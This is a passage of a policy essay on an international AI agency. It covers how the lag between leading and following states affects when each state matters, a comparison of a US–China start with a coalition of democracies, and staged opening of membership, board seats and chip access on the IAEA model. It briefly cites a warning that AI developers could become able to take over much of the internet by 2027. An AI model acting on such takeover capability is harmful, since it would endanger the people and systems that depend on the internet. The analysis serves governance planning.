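A follower matters if its lag behind the leader is shorter than the time defenders need. If defences took six months, only the leader would matter. If they took 14 months, all 60 states would have each new ability two months before the defences were ready.

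If the leader alone paused for five months at month 0, the second state would then reach each new ability three months after the leader instead of eight, and the downloadable model would follow after seven months instead of twelve. Defences take ten months, so all 60 states would get each new ability before anyone could defend against it. The pause would help if defenders used the five months to get ahead, or if the followers slowed down too, as they might if they had been copying the leader. The shorter lags are the main reason to include at least the second state in any agreement on pacing.

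Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, the figure used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so they trail the frontier by at least that much. If Amodei's warning is right and the lag holds, American developers could become able to take over much of the internet between March and September 2027, and Chinese developers between October 2027 and April 2028. Nobody knows how long it would take to build defences against such a takeover.

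Computing capacity also limits the spread, because a state with few chips can run a downloaded model but not thousands of copies of it. If the danger comes from large numbers of agents working together, fewer than 60 states in the example would matter. If one copy is enough, as it might be for advice on making a pathogen, nearly every state would matter.

### Two founders, a few or many

The case for starting with the United States and China is that they matter most under either threshold and each needs assurance mainly about the other. Besides the channel for incidents, they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

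The objection is that a dispute between the two governments over another issue could end a two-member body, with no third member to keep it going. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the Shenzhen talks also covered tariffs, farm exports, the trade truce and oil shipping, and the United States had tightened its chip controls just before them. A Euronews headline from the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), also suggests that the two leaders were far from wanting an agency.

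Belfield, Amodei and others would start with democracies instead. Their governments can share secret test results more safely, and they already hold the chips that would attract other states. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer to help write standards, provided that governments and civil society took part and could enforce the result. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* replies that risks on the scale Amodei describes extend beyond the coalition's borders, and that democracies weaken their standing as rule-makers when they write rules without others. Belfield himself worries that safeguards others ignore could hold the allies back.

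A coalition of democracies could still use some of its lead to slow down a little. With a lead of seven months, it could lose three or four and stay ahead. It could not do this repeatedly, so it would need China's agreement within a year or two.

One argument for opening early is that accession takes time. In the example, if the threshold is fixed, 60 states matter from month 12. If negotiating with a typical state takes 18 months, the agency has to start inviting them six months before the leader crosses the threshold. Governments are also more likely to accept rules they helped to write, as China understood when it let European states negotiate the AIIB's charter. Guey and colleagues describe the Shanghai organization's approach as a bet that many states will prefer a body whose only membership requirement is sovereignty. If the agency waits, those states may have already joined another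 one.

Supporters of a small start reply that the wide bodies gained so many members by asking very little of them. Velasco and colleagues expected a summit open to every country to lose focus and produce weaker agreements. Each additional government could also leak test results. The case for a small start is convincing for inspections, because few states have anything to inspect. It is much weaker for incident reports, help with defences and export rules, because an agency that waited for models to spread before expanding would act too late.

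### Opening membership, votes and access separately

An agency need not give every member the same benefits. The nuclear system already separates membership, board seats, and access to reactors and uranium. Almost any state can join the IAEA, and 178 of the 193 UN members had done so when Belfield wrote, but its board has only 35 seats. The outgoing board fills 13 of them with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the whole membership elects the other 22. Access to reactors and uranium depends mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India has sat on the IAEA's board since 1957, half a century before the Nuclear Suppliers Group let it buy foreign uranium.

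| Layer | What it gives | When founders could open it | Main risk to founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Incident reports, training, a vote on the budget | At the start, to every state | Slow meetings |
| Board seats | A vote on standards and inspections | Some at the start, more as capability spreads | Rivals that block decisions |
| Access to chips and models | Purchases on agreed terms | When inspectors confirm that a state complies | States that comply briefly, then withdraw |
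| Test secrets | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Only to states with their own testers | Leaks |

Opening membership to all states would partly meet the demand for a voice, and it would give small states someone to call when a foreign agent attacked their hospitals. Board seats need more care because a single hostile member can obstruct a body that decides by consensus, as Russia does at Wassenaar. For example, the board could have 12 seats for states with leading developers or chipmakers and 12 elected seats, and a new standard could require 16 votes, including at least seven from each group. No single state could then block a decision, but six states from either group could. The founders would keep this protection even if membership grew from 30 to 190, because the board would stay the same size.

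The United States and China would probably object that a board could outvote them, and they could refuse to let inspectors in. The IAEA avoided this problem in nuclear-weapon states by inspecting only the facilities they offer. An AI agency would have to inspect its most powerful members first, so the IAEA is a better model for its membership rules than for its inspections. The United States and China might accept more oversight if the board set standards but each government made the final decision about its own developers, and access to chips depended on whether others trusted that decision.

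In practice, the proposals differ most over access. Trager's certification would let a state trade with members without sitting on any board, and the state could gain or lose certification as its conduct changed. Under Amodei's plan, China could take part in safety talks while the chip controls stayed. Under Belfield's, an outsider that accepted the standards could buy chips, which would give China a route to them that the present controls do not. Smaller states could follow a simpler order, in which they joined first, gained access once inspectors had confirmed that they complied, and got a board seat only if they were elected or became important producers. Few states wanted to become adherents to export-control regimes, because they would have rules to follow and little in return. An AI agency could have the same problem, since a state that accepts inspections without a vote will expect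 chips, models or help with its defences.
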